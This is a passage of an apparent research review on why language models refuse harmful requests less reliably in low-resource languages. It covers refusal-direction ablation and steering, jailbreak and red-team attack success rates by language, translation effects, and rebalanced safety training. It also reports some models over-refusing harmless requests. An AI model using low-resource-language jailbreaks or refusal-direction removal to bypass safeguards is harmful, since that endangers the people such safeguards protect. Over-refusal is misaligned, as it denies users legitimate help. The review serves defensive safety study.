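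Tokenisation may explain part of the drop. Qwen uses about eight tokens per English word for Telugu and about five for Amharic, but it also uses about five for Hindi, where the AUC fell much less. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenisation from that of scarce data. The paper also contradicts itself by describing the 200 harmful XSTest requests as safe. This is probably a slip in wording, since XSTest does contain 200 unsafe requests.

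Other studies raise similar doubts. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and structure. With plain translations, the two were easy to tell apart in most of the 18 languages, but accuracy was close to chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the models' late layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested similar classifiers and found that they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another. The thresholds that Aziz and colleagues set with Alpaca requests may therefore work less well on the questions people actually ask.

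### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated their method on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, removing each language's refusal direction to see whether refusals depended on it.

The English and Belarusian directions affected refusal in all the languages tested, though the Belarusian one had only a weak effect in Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect on refusal, even in their own languages. Qwen already complied with about 90% of harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, so the study measured each change as a share of the room left for compliance to rise:

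$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the compliance rate. For the Tajik direction in Tajik, $\Delta$ was 0. For the Bashkir direction in Bashkir, $\Delta$ was −1.30, because compliance fell from 88% to 72% when it should have risen.

Adding the English direction is the more relevant test for repairing a model. It cut compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. So the English refusal mechanism works in Bashkir and Tajik, but much less reliably than in Belarusian. Stronger steering might have reduced compliance further, since Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages need it.

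The failure of the Bashkir and Tajik directions is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues' method discards harmful examples that the model is inclined to answer, which would be most of them in these languages, and the few that remained may have given a noisy direction. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one in layers after the one tested, and the Tajik direction in layers before it, so some of the signal may be in other layers. However, harmful and harmless requests were poorly separated at the tested layer in both languages, with silhouette scores of 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir, compared with 0.36 in English and 0.17 in Belarusian. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which may have helped the model, although the study did not test this.

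### African languages and localised requests

A translated request keeps its English content, so an English-trained model may recognise it more easily than a request that a local speaker would write. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared translated and localised requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote the localised versions.

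The team computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests in English, $r_{\text{en}}$, and in each target language, $r_{\text{target}}$. They then calculated how much of the English difference remained:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

In the two-number example, the retained share for Swahili would be 60%, because the harmful request outscores the harmless one by 3 points in Swahili and 5 in English. In the three main models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. For translated requests, the share was negative in half of the twelve combinations of model and language, so harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones in those combinations.

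Localisation made little difference. In Llama, the retained share for Swahili was 27% for translated requests and 28% for localised ones. The estimated probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal was about 1% for both kinds. The signal was already weak for translated requests, so unfamiliar cultural content can't be the main reason for the weak signal in these models.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Their evidence for the encoding is that the activations for translated and localised harmful requests differed from those for harmless ones in almost the same way. But that would also happen if both kinds of harmful request differed from the harmless ones only in topic or style. Native speakers did see Mistral give a fluent, harmful answer in Swahili, which shows that it understood the request but not that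 it recognised the harm. In other languages, many replies were repetitive or garbled, especially in Amharic. The team also describe their evidence as correlational, because they measured activations without changing them.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) steered models' internal activations along a direction computed only from English requests. This made Llama 3.1 70B refuse nearly all harmful requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. However, Faruna didn't measure how many harmless requests the 70B model refused, and the same method made the smaller Llama 3 8B refuse almost all of them. A manual check of 128 replies also found that most "refusals" from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models only expressed uncertainty about the language. These results are best treated as preliminary. Faruna also reports that Qwen2.5 7B refused 11% of harmful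 requests in Arabic before steering, while Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5%.

### A model built for Indian languages

Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and major Indian languages, is the clearest case of a model that recognises harm but does not refuse. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, so differences in topic are less likely to explain their results than those from PolyRefuse.

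Two directions have a cosine of 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle of the network, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with those of the Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal came mostly in later layers and had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harmfulness direction. Recognition of harm was therefore largely shared between languages, while refusal depended on a separate, later process.

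This later process was more specific to each language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this as a possible cause of the safety gap.

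They also showed that the harm signal can cause refusals. When they added the harmfulness direction at every step of writing the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. Given the sample size, the true figure for the harmful requests could be anywhere from 50% to 78%. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced refusals about 13% of the time.

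Even in this model, recognition was stronger in English, where the average difference between harmful and harmless requests was about one and a half times as large as in any Indian language. Sarvam-30B also reasons mostly in English before it answers, which may make its harm signal more uniform than that of other models. Its developers built it for these languages, so it is a poor guide to languages that barely appear in a model's training data. Kompella and Mahajan found a similar late refusal process in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but did not test whether repeatedly adding the harmfulness direction restores refusals in that model.

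### Requests that the model does not understand

A model may also fail because it doesn't understand the request well enough to recognise harm or decide whether to refuse. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99% of requests in English, but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages. Other, mostly larger models identified 60% to 95% in those languages.

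The small models gave harmful answers less often in the lower-resource languages (53%) than in English (64%), but refusals stayed near 25% while unusable replies rose from 8% to 22%. Nearly all the studies of activations described above used models of this size, so in some of the cases they count as failures to refuse, the model may not have understood the request.

A model could give a request a high harmfulness score without understanding it, because recognising the word for "bomb" takes much less knowledge of Amharic than working out what the user wants to do with one. A score based on such words would separate bomb-making requests from recipes, but not from harmless requests that contain the same words. This would explain why the AUC was high with Alpaca requests and much lower with XSTest, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

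### Why the results conflict

Differences between languages and models can't fully explain the conflict, because Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda, and Oppong and colleagues all tested Qwen2.5 in Swahili and Amharic. Harm was easy to detect in both languages when the harmless comparison was Alpaca requests, but much harder to detect, especially in Amharic, when the comparison was look-alike requests. In Oppong and colleagues' test, the retained share was slightly negative in both languages.

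The choice of requests probably explains most of this difference, because Balani and Panda changed the requests while using the same models and languages. The measure also matters, since a small retained share can occur with a high AUC if scores within each group vary little. A negative share is hard to reconcile with a high AUC, but the studies also used different layers and different harmful requests, and either difference could have changed the share's sign.

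Results still vary by language and model. Qwen2.5-14B behaved much more like an English-speaking model in Belarusian than in Bashkir. Before any repair, Gemma 2 refused 86% of harmful Swahili requests, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 23%. Some failures in Qwen, Llama and Sarvam-30B look like missing refusals, because adding the direction restored many refusals. In Amharic, recognition of harm itself seems weak, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

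The best choice of data therefore depends on the model and the language. Where the harm signal is clear, a small amount of safety data should raise refusal rates substantially, and *Who Bridges Safety?* offers a way to aim such training at the parts of a model that several languages share. Where the signal is weak, safety data could still raise refusal rates, but a model might learn to refuse any request that contains an alarming word, including harmless questions about medicine or crime. A weak signal would also help explain why Shen and colleagues' reward model did no better than chance in low-resource languages.

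None of these studies changed the pretraining data, so they can't show whether more text in a language would improve a model's recognition of harm. Researchers could test this fairly easily. They could have native Amharic speakers write harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, measure a model's AUC at telling them apart, continue its pretraining on Amharic text, and measure again. If the AUC rose but the refusal rate didn't, the model would be a good candidate for training on a small amount of Amharic safety data.

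## Whether a language's share of the data predicts its safety gap

The explanations so far assume that models tend to be less safe in languages with less data. Sceptics doubt this for two reasons. First, some of the measured gap may come from bad translations, models misunderstanding requests, or graders misjudging answers. These problems are usually worst in languages with little text, so they could make a model look less safe in those languages even if it refused equally reliably in all of them. Second, some models are least safe in English, the language with the most data.

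Grading errors alone can be as large as some gaps. Zhang and colleagues had three language models grade the same 9,450 answers. The graders disagreed about whether an answer was safe in 16% of cases in Javanese and 9.5% in English. Switching from one grader to another raised GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate from 6.6% to 9.7%. A difference of two or three points between languages is therefore weak evidence of a safety gap by itself.

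### Five models in 24 European languages

Kanepajs and colleagues ran the most direct test of data share. They sent 100 harmful requests in each of the EU's 24 official languages to five leading models from mid-2024, then compared the results with each language's share of Common Crawl, which ranged from 43.8% for English to 0.0044% for Maltese.

They used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some other quantity:

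$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln s)}}$$

Here $s$ is the language's share in per cent. A negative $\beta_1$ means that the model gives more unsafe answers in languages with smaller shares. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it is almost certainly natural. The team also fitted a straight line to the same data, and both fits should give the same average unsafe rate. For GPT-4o, both give about 7.1% with natural logarithms, but 6.5% and 6.7% with base-10 logarithms.

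For GPT-4o, $\beta_1$ was −0.15. Dividing a language's share by 100 lowers its natural logarithm by 4.61, so the odds of an unsafe answer (the probability of an unsafe answer divided by the probability of any other) change by a factor of

$$e^{-0.15 \times (-4.61)} = e^{0.69} \approx 2.0$$

A hundredfold smaller share therefore doubles the odds of an unsafe response. The fitted unsafe rate is 6.2% for a language with 1% of the corpus, roughly the share of Czech, and 11.7% for a language with 0.01%. The table shows the same calculation for all five models. Its last two columns are rates from the fitted curves, not measurements.

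| Model | $\beta_1$ | Odds multiplied by, for a hundredfold smaller share | Unsafe in English (%) | Unsafe in Maltese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 (significant) | 2.4 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 (significant) | 2.0 | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Claude and Gemini gave too few unsafe answers to show whether share matters for them. Each gave an unsafe answer 1 to 1.5% of the time, or about 30 times in 2,400 requests. The margin of error on $\beta_1$ is therefore roughly 0.2 either way, so the true effect could be zero or larger than GPT-4o's. Both models were also very cautious in every language. Claude refused about 71% of the harmless requests that looked harmful, and Gemini about 89%. Llama is a better counterexample because it gave over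 100 unsafe answers, enough to detect an effect as strong as GPT-4o's.

Even the significant results depend heavily on three languages. English, Irish and Maltese account for about two thirds of the variation in the logarithm of data share, and no language falls between Latvian (0.088%) and Irish (0.0069%). ChatGPT's list of supported languages at the time included neither Irish nor Maltese. If Google Translate garbled many requests in those two languages, the estimates could be quite inaccurate.

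In the Latvian check, leaving out the two requests that translation had made harmless lowers GPT-4o's rate from 7.4% to 6.6%. An error of that size couldn't produce the nine-point difference between English and Maltese, though translations into Maltese may well be worse.

A language's share of the training data had no significant effect on how often the models refused harmless requests. This result fits better with a model that has more trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones in languages with little data, as Balani and Panda found with requests that only sound harmful. If GPT-4o refused less of everything in those languages, its refusals of harmless requests should have fallen too.

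### Ability and data share

A language's share of the web is the same for every model, but models differ a lot in how well they use the language. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether this ability correlates with safety. They sent 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an English test set, to six models in ten languages. They compared the rates of unsafe responses with the models' accuracy on a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge, available in eight of the languages.

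Across models and languages, accuracy and unsafe rate had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.70, on a scale from −1 to 1. Models therefore tended to be safer where they were more accurate. However, this correlation combines differences between languages with differences between models. A weak model could be inaccurate and unsafe in every language, which would strengthen the correlation even without a safety gap between languages. The last column below therefore gives the correlation across the eight languages for each model separately, calculated from the published rates.

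| Model | Accuracy in English (%) | Accuracy in Swahili (%) | Unsafe in English (%) | Unsafe in Bengali (%) | Unsafe in Swahili (%) | Correlation within the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 | 73 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | −0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91 | 75 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 | 59 | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | −0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 40 | 6.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | −0.97 |
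| Qwen2.5 14B | 79 | 39 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 | −0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72 | 35 | 11.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | −0.72 |

The relationship holds within five of the six models, and in four of them the gaps are large. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, whose unsafe rates are highest in English and Swahili and lowest in Bengali. Its rates are all low, though, and the difference between 6% and 1.5% is only nine answers.

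A model's ability in a language can explain some differences in safety gaps that the language's share of the data can't. GPT-4o was about as accurate in Swahili as Qwen2.5 7B was in English. In Bengali, Llama 3.1 8B had a safety gap of 48 points and GPT-4o had one of 4 points, a difference that the amount of Bengali on the web can't explain. But ability may not be the cause either, because developers of the most capable models probably also spend the most on safety training.

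Share also predicts safety poorly among the languages with the least text. Bengali has roughly ten times as much web text as Swahili, yet Atil and colleagues found that four of six models were less safe in Bengali on HarmBench, while four of the six were less safe in Swahili on AdvBench. They counted only unsafe answers and set invalid ones aside, so a model that understood very little Swahili could appear fairly safe in it. This may be why Qwen2.5 7B, which scored not far above chance on the Swahili knowledge test, had a lower unsafe rate in Swahili than in Bengali on HarmBench.

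### Separating the model, the language and the request

An unsafe rate can combine the effects of a model's weak general safeguards, a language that is difficult for all models, and particular requests that cause trouble in a particular language. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same exam answers.

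They tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them with four settings for how randomly the model picks its words. This gave 61 configurations. Each answered the 315 MultiJail requests ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million answers. For request $i$, configuration $j$ and language $L$, the probability of a safe answer is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

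As in the reward-model formula, $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- $\theta_j$, how safe the configuration is in general
- $\delta_{jL}$, how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this configuration is in the language than in English
- $\beta_i$, how hard it is to respond safely to the request in English
- $\gamma_L$, how much harder the language makes every request, for all configurations
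- $\tau_{iL}$, how much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict
- $\alpha_i$, how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. Here is a made-up case with $\alpha$ = 2, where the two Swahili columns differ only in $\tau$.

| | English | Swahili, $\tau$ = 0 | Swahili, $\tau$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
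| Safety, $\theta + \delta$ | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Difficulty, $\beta + \gamma + \tau$ | −0.1 | −0.1 + 0.1 = 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Probability of a safe answer | 88% | 80% | 35% |

The drop from 88% to 80% comes from the language and how the model handles it. The further drop to 35% is specific to this one request, perhaps because of a bad translation or a concept that doesn't carry over. Swahili's share of the training data could plausibly explain the first drop, but it is the same for every Swahili request, so it can't by itself explain why this one did so much worse than others.

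In the real data, the specific request mattered far more than the language. Knowing only the language predicted whether an answer would be safe with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knowing only the configuration gave 0.70, and adding the language raised this to 0.71. Knowing how other configurations had responded to the same request in the same language gave 0.89. Since each language has only one share of the web, share alone cannot predict safety better than the language itself.

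Language still had some effect. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. But Bengali, also a low-resource language, was among the other seven, so these percentages didn't follow resource level closely. Answers in low-resource languages varied more over the ten attempts. Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in $\tau$.

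These figures don't rule out large gaps in languages such as Zulu or Hmong, because the lowest-resource languages tested were Swahili and Javanese. The test also included no open models. Aziz and colleagues found that three open models refused about half as many harmful requests in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

### Models that are least safe in English

The sceptics' best evidence is that 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest unsafe rates in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. OpenAI's GPT models often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

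Many of the 22 configurations are the same model with a different randomness setting, so they aren't independent cases. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English, about the same proportion as in the full set. The finding is also much clearer for Grok than for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was only about 3% across all languages, so English can't have been far worse than the rest.

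A model might look safer in Bengali only because it failed to understand the requests. To check this, the team had GPT-4.1 mini look for Grok replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It found them for 4% of requests in Javanese, 2% in Swahili and less than 1% in Bengali and English. Removing these replies, along with requests that the service had blocked, barely changed Grok's unsafe rates:

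| | English | Javanese | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, all valid replies (%) | 22.0 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Unsafe, after the correction (%) | 22.3 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 12.5 |

The check counted any reply that engaged with the topic as genuine, so it would miss replies that misread the request. But in 300 pairs of answers reviewed manually, the English answers complied in detail, while those in low-resource languages were short refusals. Grok does seem to refuse more often in Bengali than in English, and poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the ten-point difference.

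Most of the difference came from Grok models that answer without reasoning first. Their unsafe rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions. Nobody has a tested explanation. xAI may have trained the models to be more permissive in ways that mainly affected their English responses. That would also be a failure of cross-lingual transfer, but one that left English less safe than Bengali.

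On XSafety, a different multilingual test set, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English. Eight GPT configurations showed this pattern for the first time, while eight fewer Grok configurations did. One odd set of requests is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole effect, but the choice of requests can change which models look less safe in English.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested six small open models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in nine languages. Before any further training, these models too usually complied with harmful requests less often outside English. Gemma 3 1B, for instance, complied with 30.2% of them in English, 17.7% in Portuguese and 16.6% in Hindi. With models this small, weaker ability in Portuguese and Hindi may partly explain the lower rates.

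### How much depends on translation

The evidence on translation looks contradictory. In the 61-configuration study, translation quality was almost unrelated to which requests caused extra trouble in a language. Better translations went with slightly lower values of $\tau$, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explained about 1% of the variation. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations, and their ratings had an even weaker correlation of −0.01.

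Bad translations did matter in extreme cases. Translations rated poor or unintelligible had an average $\tau$ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the requests with the largest gaps, including a Bengali version that translated illegal drugs as medicine. A model's answer to such a question may be sensible and still count as unsafe. Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or worse and found noticeable problems in another 66, although MultiJail's translators were also native speakers.

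Even a well-translated request may not be comparable to the original. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with large gaps and judged that 12 involved a concept or framing that didn't carry over, such as American social security numbers. A language model also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or mostly harmless, so some of MultiJail's "unsafe" answers may have been acceptable in any language.

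Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality the critical factor in whether attacks succeed in low-resource languages. They measured it by translating each prompt back into English and comparing it with the original. In multi-turn conversations, translation quality correlated with the attack success rate at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the quality metric. Xhosa and Zulu had the worst translations and the lowest attack success rates.

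Both results can be true because the weak correlation is between individual requests within the same language, while the strong one is probably between whole languages. The paper doesn't state how many data points it used, but correlations above 0.9 would be very surprising for single conversations that either succeed or fail. Correlating the average quality scores and average success rates of the four African languages gives 0.87 on one of the three measures. With only four points, even 0.92 could easily be chance. Any other difference between the languages that follows the same order, including how well the models write them, would also produce a high correlation.

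The studies also translated their prompts differently. MultiJail's human translations are mostly good, so translation errors can contribute little to a correlation. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate for conversations, where an error in any turn can derail the exchange. A garbled prompt in the middle of a conversation tends to make the attack fail, which makes the model look safer. A mistranslated single request can instead make the model look less safe, because a grader may mark a harmless answer as unsafe.

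They also had native speakers correct the translations and adapt the conversations as they went. The success rates rose in every language:

| Language | Scripted conversations (%) | Human testers (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | 20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | 1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | 12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | 12.3 |

The paper treats the rises in Zulu and Xhosa as confirmation that poor translation had made the attacks less effective. But the rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, so human testers evidently did better mainly because they could adapt. The rates in Zulu and Xhosa rose slightly less than the English rate and stayed 26 and 30 points below it. If poor translation had been the main obstacle, correcting it should have narrowed that difference.

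This comparison is rough because the human tests covered only three of the seven models and used only one Swahili speaker. Testers' success rates in Zulu ranged from 29% to 79%, so their skill mattered a great deal. Still, the comparison suggests another possible explanation, that the models were too weak in Zulu and Xhosa to sustain a harmful conversation.

Poor translation also can't be ruled out as a cause of the measured gaps when tests use machine translation for dozens of low-resource languages. Migone's 79-language study, for example, could not separate differences between language families from the effects of bad translations.

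### Whether the answers were useful

An answer can count as unsafe even if it is useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 43% attack success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic, and found that the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. The earlier paper had shown only the beginning of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full answers contained nothing usable about explosives.

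Their alternative, StrongREJECT, scores how useful an answer is instead of just whether the model refused. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the method converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is then

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that isn't a refusal and gets 3 for specificity and 2 for being convincing converts to 0.5 and 0.25, so it scores 0.375. A test that only asks whether the model refused would count the same answer as a complete success. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, searching for typical refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT score was off by 0.01 on average.

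Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreak methods to Dolphin, a model without safety training that almost never refuses. The methods that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same methods also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. This trend covers many kinds of jailbreak, so it doesn't measure the loss of capability from translation specifically. But using a language with little training data could plausibly both reduce refusals and make answers worse.

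This verdict on the Scots Gaelic answers partly conflicts with the findings of Yong and colleagues, who described coherent replies but also saw misreadings, such as taking a computer script for the script of a play. The published examples are too few to show which account is more accurate for Scots Gaelic, let alone Zulu. Still, the 2023 attack success rates probably overstate how much practical help GPT-4 gave attackers in such languages.

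The safety gap still matters. Scoring answers by how useful their instructions are suits questions about weapons or fraud, but it would miss much of the harm in a vague, encouraging answer to someone who asks in Swahili about hiding self-harm. Low answer quality is also a weak safeguard, because answers become more useful as models get better at the language.

### Why web share is only a proxy

Common Crawl shares are a proxy for training mixes that developers have not disclosed. Those mixes can differ from the web because developers filter text, add other sources and often give some languages more weight. A language's Common Crawl share could therefore have failed to predict Llama's behaviour either because data don't matter or because Meta's mix differs from the web's. Kanepajs and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the two needs more investigation.

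A language's share of the data also doesn't reflect what models learn from related languages. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, according to Marx and Dunaiski, but human testers got harmful answers 89% of the time in Afrikaans and 63% in Swahili. Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch, which has nearly 200 times as much web text, so models probably understand Afrikaans much better than Swahili, and this better understanding made harmful answers more common.

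Web share is an even weaker guide to safety data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found that the severity of gaps in these datasets cleanly followed the languages' resource levels in only two of six categories. In one category, the higher-resource languages had the more severe gaps. Safety data also depends on what a research community chooses to build. Swahili, for example, has misinformation data because an election gave researchers a reason to collect it. The paper concludes that resource level limits how much good data a community can produce but doesn't determine what it produces.

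Hawkins and colleagues used another proxy, ranking nine languages on a scale from 0 to 5 that counts both plain text and labelled data. They fine-tuned six models on harmless examples and measured how much compliance with harmful requests changed. In two of the three smallest models, compliance rose more in languages with more data, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. The larger models showed no significant relationship. With nine languages and twelve correlations tested, one or both of the significant results could be chance, but they don't support the idea that safety is always most fragile in the languages with the least data.

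A language's share of the data is therefore most useful as a first guess at the safety gap in models whose safeguards work well in English but only partly elsewhere. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 fit this description in the EU test. Very cautious models give too few unsafe answers to tell whether the guess holds for them, and for Grok it would often be wrong. In the languages with the least data, unsafe answers may become rarer again because the model can't write a useful one.

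Even where a language's share of the data predicts its safety gap, the correlation doesn't identify the cause, because a shortage of pretraining text, a shortage of safety data and poor translation would all produce it.

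## What rebalancing the safety-training data has achieved

Several teams have tested the safety-data explanation by changing the languages in a model's safety data. In early attempts, Self-Defence more than halved ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses outside English, but Shen and colleagues got only weak gains in low-resource languages. Most later experiments made models much safer in many languages. It's hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the mix of languages, because datasets with more languages are usually also bigger.

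### Human-written requests in eight languages

In 2024, most multilingual safety data were translations from English. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, instead paid native speakers to write harmful requests in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. They collected 7,419 requests, about 900 per language. The writers labelled each one as a global harm, which people anywhere would recognise, or a local harm, which takes knowledge of a particular culture or history to understand. About a third were local, including a request in Filipino that demeans the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines.

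The team then trained Aya 23, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in six of the languages, leaving out Serbian and Filipino. They took 100 requests per language, half global and half local, and had a larger model write variations. Two models answered each variation, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples. One version of the training data had 15% safety examples and 85% general examples. Other versions had only safety examples or none. The experiment varied the share of safety data, but every language started with the same number of requests, so it can't show the effect of an uneven mix of languages.

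With the 15% mix, supervised training cut Aya 23's share of harmful answers by 56.6%. Adding DPO gave about the same reduction (54.7%) and a 71% win rate against the original model on ordinary requests, so the model became both safer and more helpful. DPO without the supervised stage reduced harmful answers less and had a win rate of only 48%.

On the human-written requests, harmful answers fell most in Arabic (by 79.0%) and Hindi (by 72.4%) and least in French (by 32.1%), where answers to local harms got worse. Aakanksha and colleagues suspect that safety training helps most in languages with less text in pretraining. Shen and colleagues found the opposite, but none of these six languages is low-resource.

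Versions of the model were also trained on only one kind of harm. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after supervised training and DPO. The first row is calculated from the published reductions.

| Safety data | Local requests (%) | Global requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26 | 36 |
| Global harms only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local harms only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

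Training on local harms also reduced global harms, and vice versa. Surprisingly, local data worked best even on global requests. This advantage was much smaller with supervised training alone (11.0% for local data and 12.7% for global data), so the larger advantage with DPO may be partly due to chance in a single run.

GPT-4 graded all these answers, and it was lenient. In a sample that native speakers also rated, GPT-4 judged 30.8% of the original model's answers harmful and 14.4% of the DPO model's. By the native speakers' ratings, the training still cut harmful answers by almost half, from 56.7% to 30.5%.

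### Four mixes of twelve European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* varied the training languages. Its RefusEU dataset has 2,889 training pairs in each of 12 languages. Each pair contains two answers to a harmful request, a refusal marked as preferred and a compliant reply marked as rejected. A language model wrote the requests directly in each language, which avoids most translation errors.

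A researcher checked 100 preference pairs per language using machine translation. All the preferred answers were safe refusals, but the rejected answers were dangerous in only 57 of the German pairs and 63 of the French and Latvian ones. The remaining pairs train a model to prefer a refusal to a reply that may have been harmless, which could encourage over-refusal.

The team applied DPO to two Llama models, using four selections from this data. The higher-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The second group is lower-resource only by comparison, since Czech alone makes up about 1% of the web. The table gives average attack success rates.

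| Training data | Pairs | 8B, higher-resource (%) | 8B, lower-resource (%) | 70B, higher-resource (%) | 70B, lower-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
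| All twelve equally | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Meta's own safety training | unknown | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |

The 70-billion-parameter model's results match the safety-data explanation. Training in English alone left attack success rates of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, while balanced training brought every language below 1.5%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, however, balanced data gave the worst result of the four in lower-resource languages. The paper states that balanced data gave the lowest rates for both models, but its table shows that the smaller model's average over all 12 languages was 3.5% with balanced data, 2.5% with English only and 2.1% with everything except English.

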